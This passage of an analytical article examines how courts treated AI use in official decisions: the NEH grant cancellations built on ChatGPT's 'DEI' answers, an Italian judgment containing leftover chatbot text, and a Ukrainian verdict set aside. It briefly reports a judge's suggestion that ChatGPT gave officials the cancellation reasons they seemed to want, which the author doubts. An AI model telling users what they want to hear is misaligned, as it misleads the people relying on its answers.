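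The answers were often absurd. ChatGPT's answer was "yes" for a history of how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes, but its explanation only summarised the project and added "#DEI", without identifying any connection. The answer was also "yes" for a project to recover damaged ancient texts attributed to Moses, with the explanation that the texts would give insight into Jewish thought. For a plan to digitise old books with movable flaps, the explanation referred to "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

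Fox copied the answers into the final lists under the heading "DEI Rationale". About 1,477 grants were on the lists for cancellation, and about 40 awarded under President Biden were not cancelled. The letters to grant holders contained none of this, only standard wording about the agency's priorities and the president's agenda. They went out under the name of the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, who had not written them and did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT.

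The ChatGPT material almost stayed out of the case. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record, and none explained how it had selected the grants. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that this could not be the whole record, which US law defines as everything that decision-makers "directly or indirectly considered". She ordered the government to add to it and allowed the plaintiffs to seek further evidence. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, including the material on ChatGPT. Lawyers also questioned Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald under oath, which people who challenge official decisions can rarely do.

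Earlier in 2025, McMahon had found that the plaintiffs had not yet shown they were likely to prove that DOGE had acted without authority. The new evidence changed that result, and she ruled for them on the claim. Emails probably mattered more to that ruling than the ChatGPT answers. McDonald had asked Fox to spare grants with no real connection to DEI, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

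### Why the spreadsheet proved so much

The ChatGPT record was simpler than a full decision log. It held the prompt, the project descriptions and the answers, but no activations or tests of which words had influenced the model. It was powerful evidence because the plaintiffs had to show why officials had cancelled the grants, and Fox had adopted ChatGPT's answers as the written rationales. Once Fox put the "yes" answer for the plastics project on a cancellation list as the rationale, it was evidence of the officials' reasoning as well as the model's output, regardless of what inside the model had produced it.

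Cavanaugh also testified that he and Fox relied on the descriptions in the spreadsheet and did not review the grant applications or project websites. The officials had therefore considered little about a project beyond the material that reached ChatGPT. An office that loses an argument about its software can usually reply that a person read the full file, but these officials had not read it.

The evidence is weaker for any single grant. Fox had also searched the descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality", and the final lists combined several sources. Adam Wolfson, an NEH official, testified that the review came to cover any grant that did not fit the new administration's priorities. The officials rejected McDonald's plea to spare projects whose rationale showed no link to DEI, so they might have cancelled the plastics grant even if ChatGPT had answered no. In that case,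 the decision would not have relied on ChatGPT's answer, even though the answer was recorded as the rationale. McMahon did not have to resolve this, because the plaintiffs challenged the selection as a whole.

Her explanation of why ChatGPT answered as it did is less certain. She thought it would not be surprising if the model had inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to cancel, and had supplied them. Models do sometimes give users what they seem to want, but the wording of the question is a simpler explanation, because almost any humanities project relates "at all" to diversity if nobody defines the term. If Fox put each description into a new conversation, the model could not have detected the repetition. She took the lack of reasoning in the answers as a sign that the model was trying to please the officials, but a 120-character limit leaves little room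 for reasoning. Resubmitting the descriptions with a neutral question, such as "What is this project mainly about?", would test her suggestion better than reading the answers.

The case also depended on luck. The prompt and answers survived because they were in a spreadsheet, not because of a government system for logging AI. If DOGE had deleted its working files daily, as the Canadian department did, the plaintiffs might have had little more than the standard letters and the officials' memories. McMahon could also see that something was missing, because the first 27 documents contained no explanation of how the grants were chosen. A judge reviewing a permit refusal that includes a neat paragraph of reasons would have no such sign that records were missing.

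This ruling differs from *Mehrara* partly because the tools differed. ChatGPT wrote new statements about the projects, whereas the evidence in *Mehrara* was that Chinook only arranged existing data. The legal tests also differ. The American definition covers whatever decision-makers considered, so it would probably include an AI summary that an official had read. The Canadian test depends on what the applicant alleges.

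### Chatbot text in a judgment

An Italian court reached a more cautious conclusion from much less evidence. A civil judge in Oristano, Sardinia, left part of a chatbot's reply in a judgment. La Verità's *Giudice usa l'Intelligenza artificiale, il collega lo grazia* quotes that part in full. In translation, it begins "Perfect. I'll build you the reasoning paragraph in the style of a judgment", and the chatbot says it will follow the approach the judge wants to adopt. The company that lost the case appealed.

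The Court of Appeal in Cagliari rejected the challenge in an order of July 2026, according to Dire's *Giustizia, 'assolto' l'uso dell'IA in una sentenza*, which relies on an account from a lawyers' association. The court accepted that the judge had evidently used generative AI to draft the text, but found that this did not prove he had delegated the interpretation of the law, the assessment of the evidence or the decision to it. L'Unione Sarda's *L’AI indossa la toga* reports the same reasoning and names the three judges on the panel. The case became widely known only in October.

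A judge can decide a case and then ask software to write up the result, as he might ask an assistant for a draft. The chatbot's leftover sentence gives this account some support because it refers to an approach that the judge wanted. But he could have asked the chatbot earlier in the same conversation which approach was best, so the sentence is consistent with both possibilities.

The rest of the conversation would be far better evidence. If the judge's first message set out his findings and asked for a paragraph, he used the chatbot to write, but if he pasted in the parties' arguments and asked who should win, he handed over at least part of the decision. Press reports do not mention the appeal court asking to see the conversation, and the losing company had no obvious way to obtain it. In the NEH case, the plaintiffs had the equivalent messages, so they did not have to argue from one stray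 sentence.

When a judge uses a chatbot, even just for help with writing, his written reasons may not record how he reached his decision. A chatbot asked to justify a chosen result can produce a persuasive paragraph for either side, which may include arguments that never occurred to the judge. In Libero Quotidiano's *Giudice scagionato, "chi gli ha scritto la sentenza*, Francesco Petrelli, who leads the association of Italian criminal lawyers, argues that opaque tools conflict with judges' duty to give rational reasons. That objection is strongest if the judge adopts arguments he has not checked. If he reads the paragraph closely and agrees with it, he can fairly call the reasons his own, though they may not be what first persuaded him.

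The lawyers' association complained of a double standard, because Italian courts have punished lawyers for using AI. La Verità reports that those lawyers had cited nonexistent judgments generated by AI, so their filings contained provable falsehoods. The reports on Oristano mention no invented law or facts, only a sentence that revealed how the judge had worked, which weakens the comparison. The company has taken the case to Italy's Supreme Court, according to TVN24's *Skorzystał ze sztucznej inteligencji. Teraz sprawa trafiła do Sądu Najwyższego*, a Polish report based on the Rome newspaper Il Messaggero.

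In July 2025, by contrast, a Ukrainian appeal court set aside a criminal verdict that it found overloaded with legal theory from ChatGPT, according to *Апелляционный суд отменил приговор, указав на использование судом первой инстанции ChatGPT*, a report in the legal newspaper Судебно-юридическая газета that quotes the decision. The judges said that this cast doubt on the trial court's own judgment. They also found that the theory had no connection to the facts of the case, and that a verdict that does not establish the facts cannot be lawful. The court would therefore probably have set the verdict aside even if a person had written all of it.

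The newspaper asked ChatGPT whether AI had written the verdict. ChatGPT estimated the chance that AI had written the entire text at about 10 to 15 per cent and rated partial use much more likely. That estimate has little value as evidence, because the model had only the finished text and no record of how the judge produced it.
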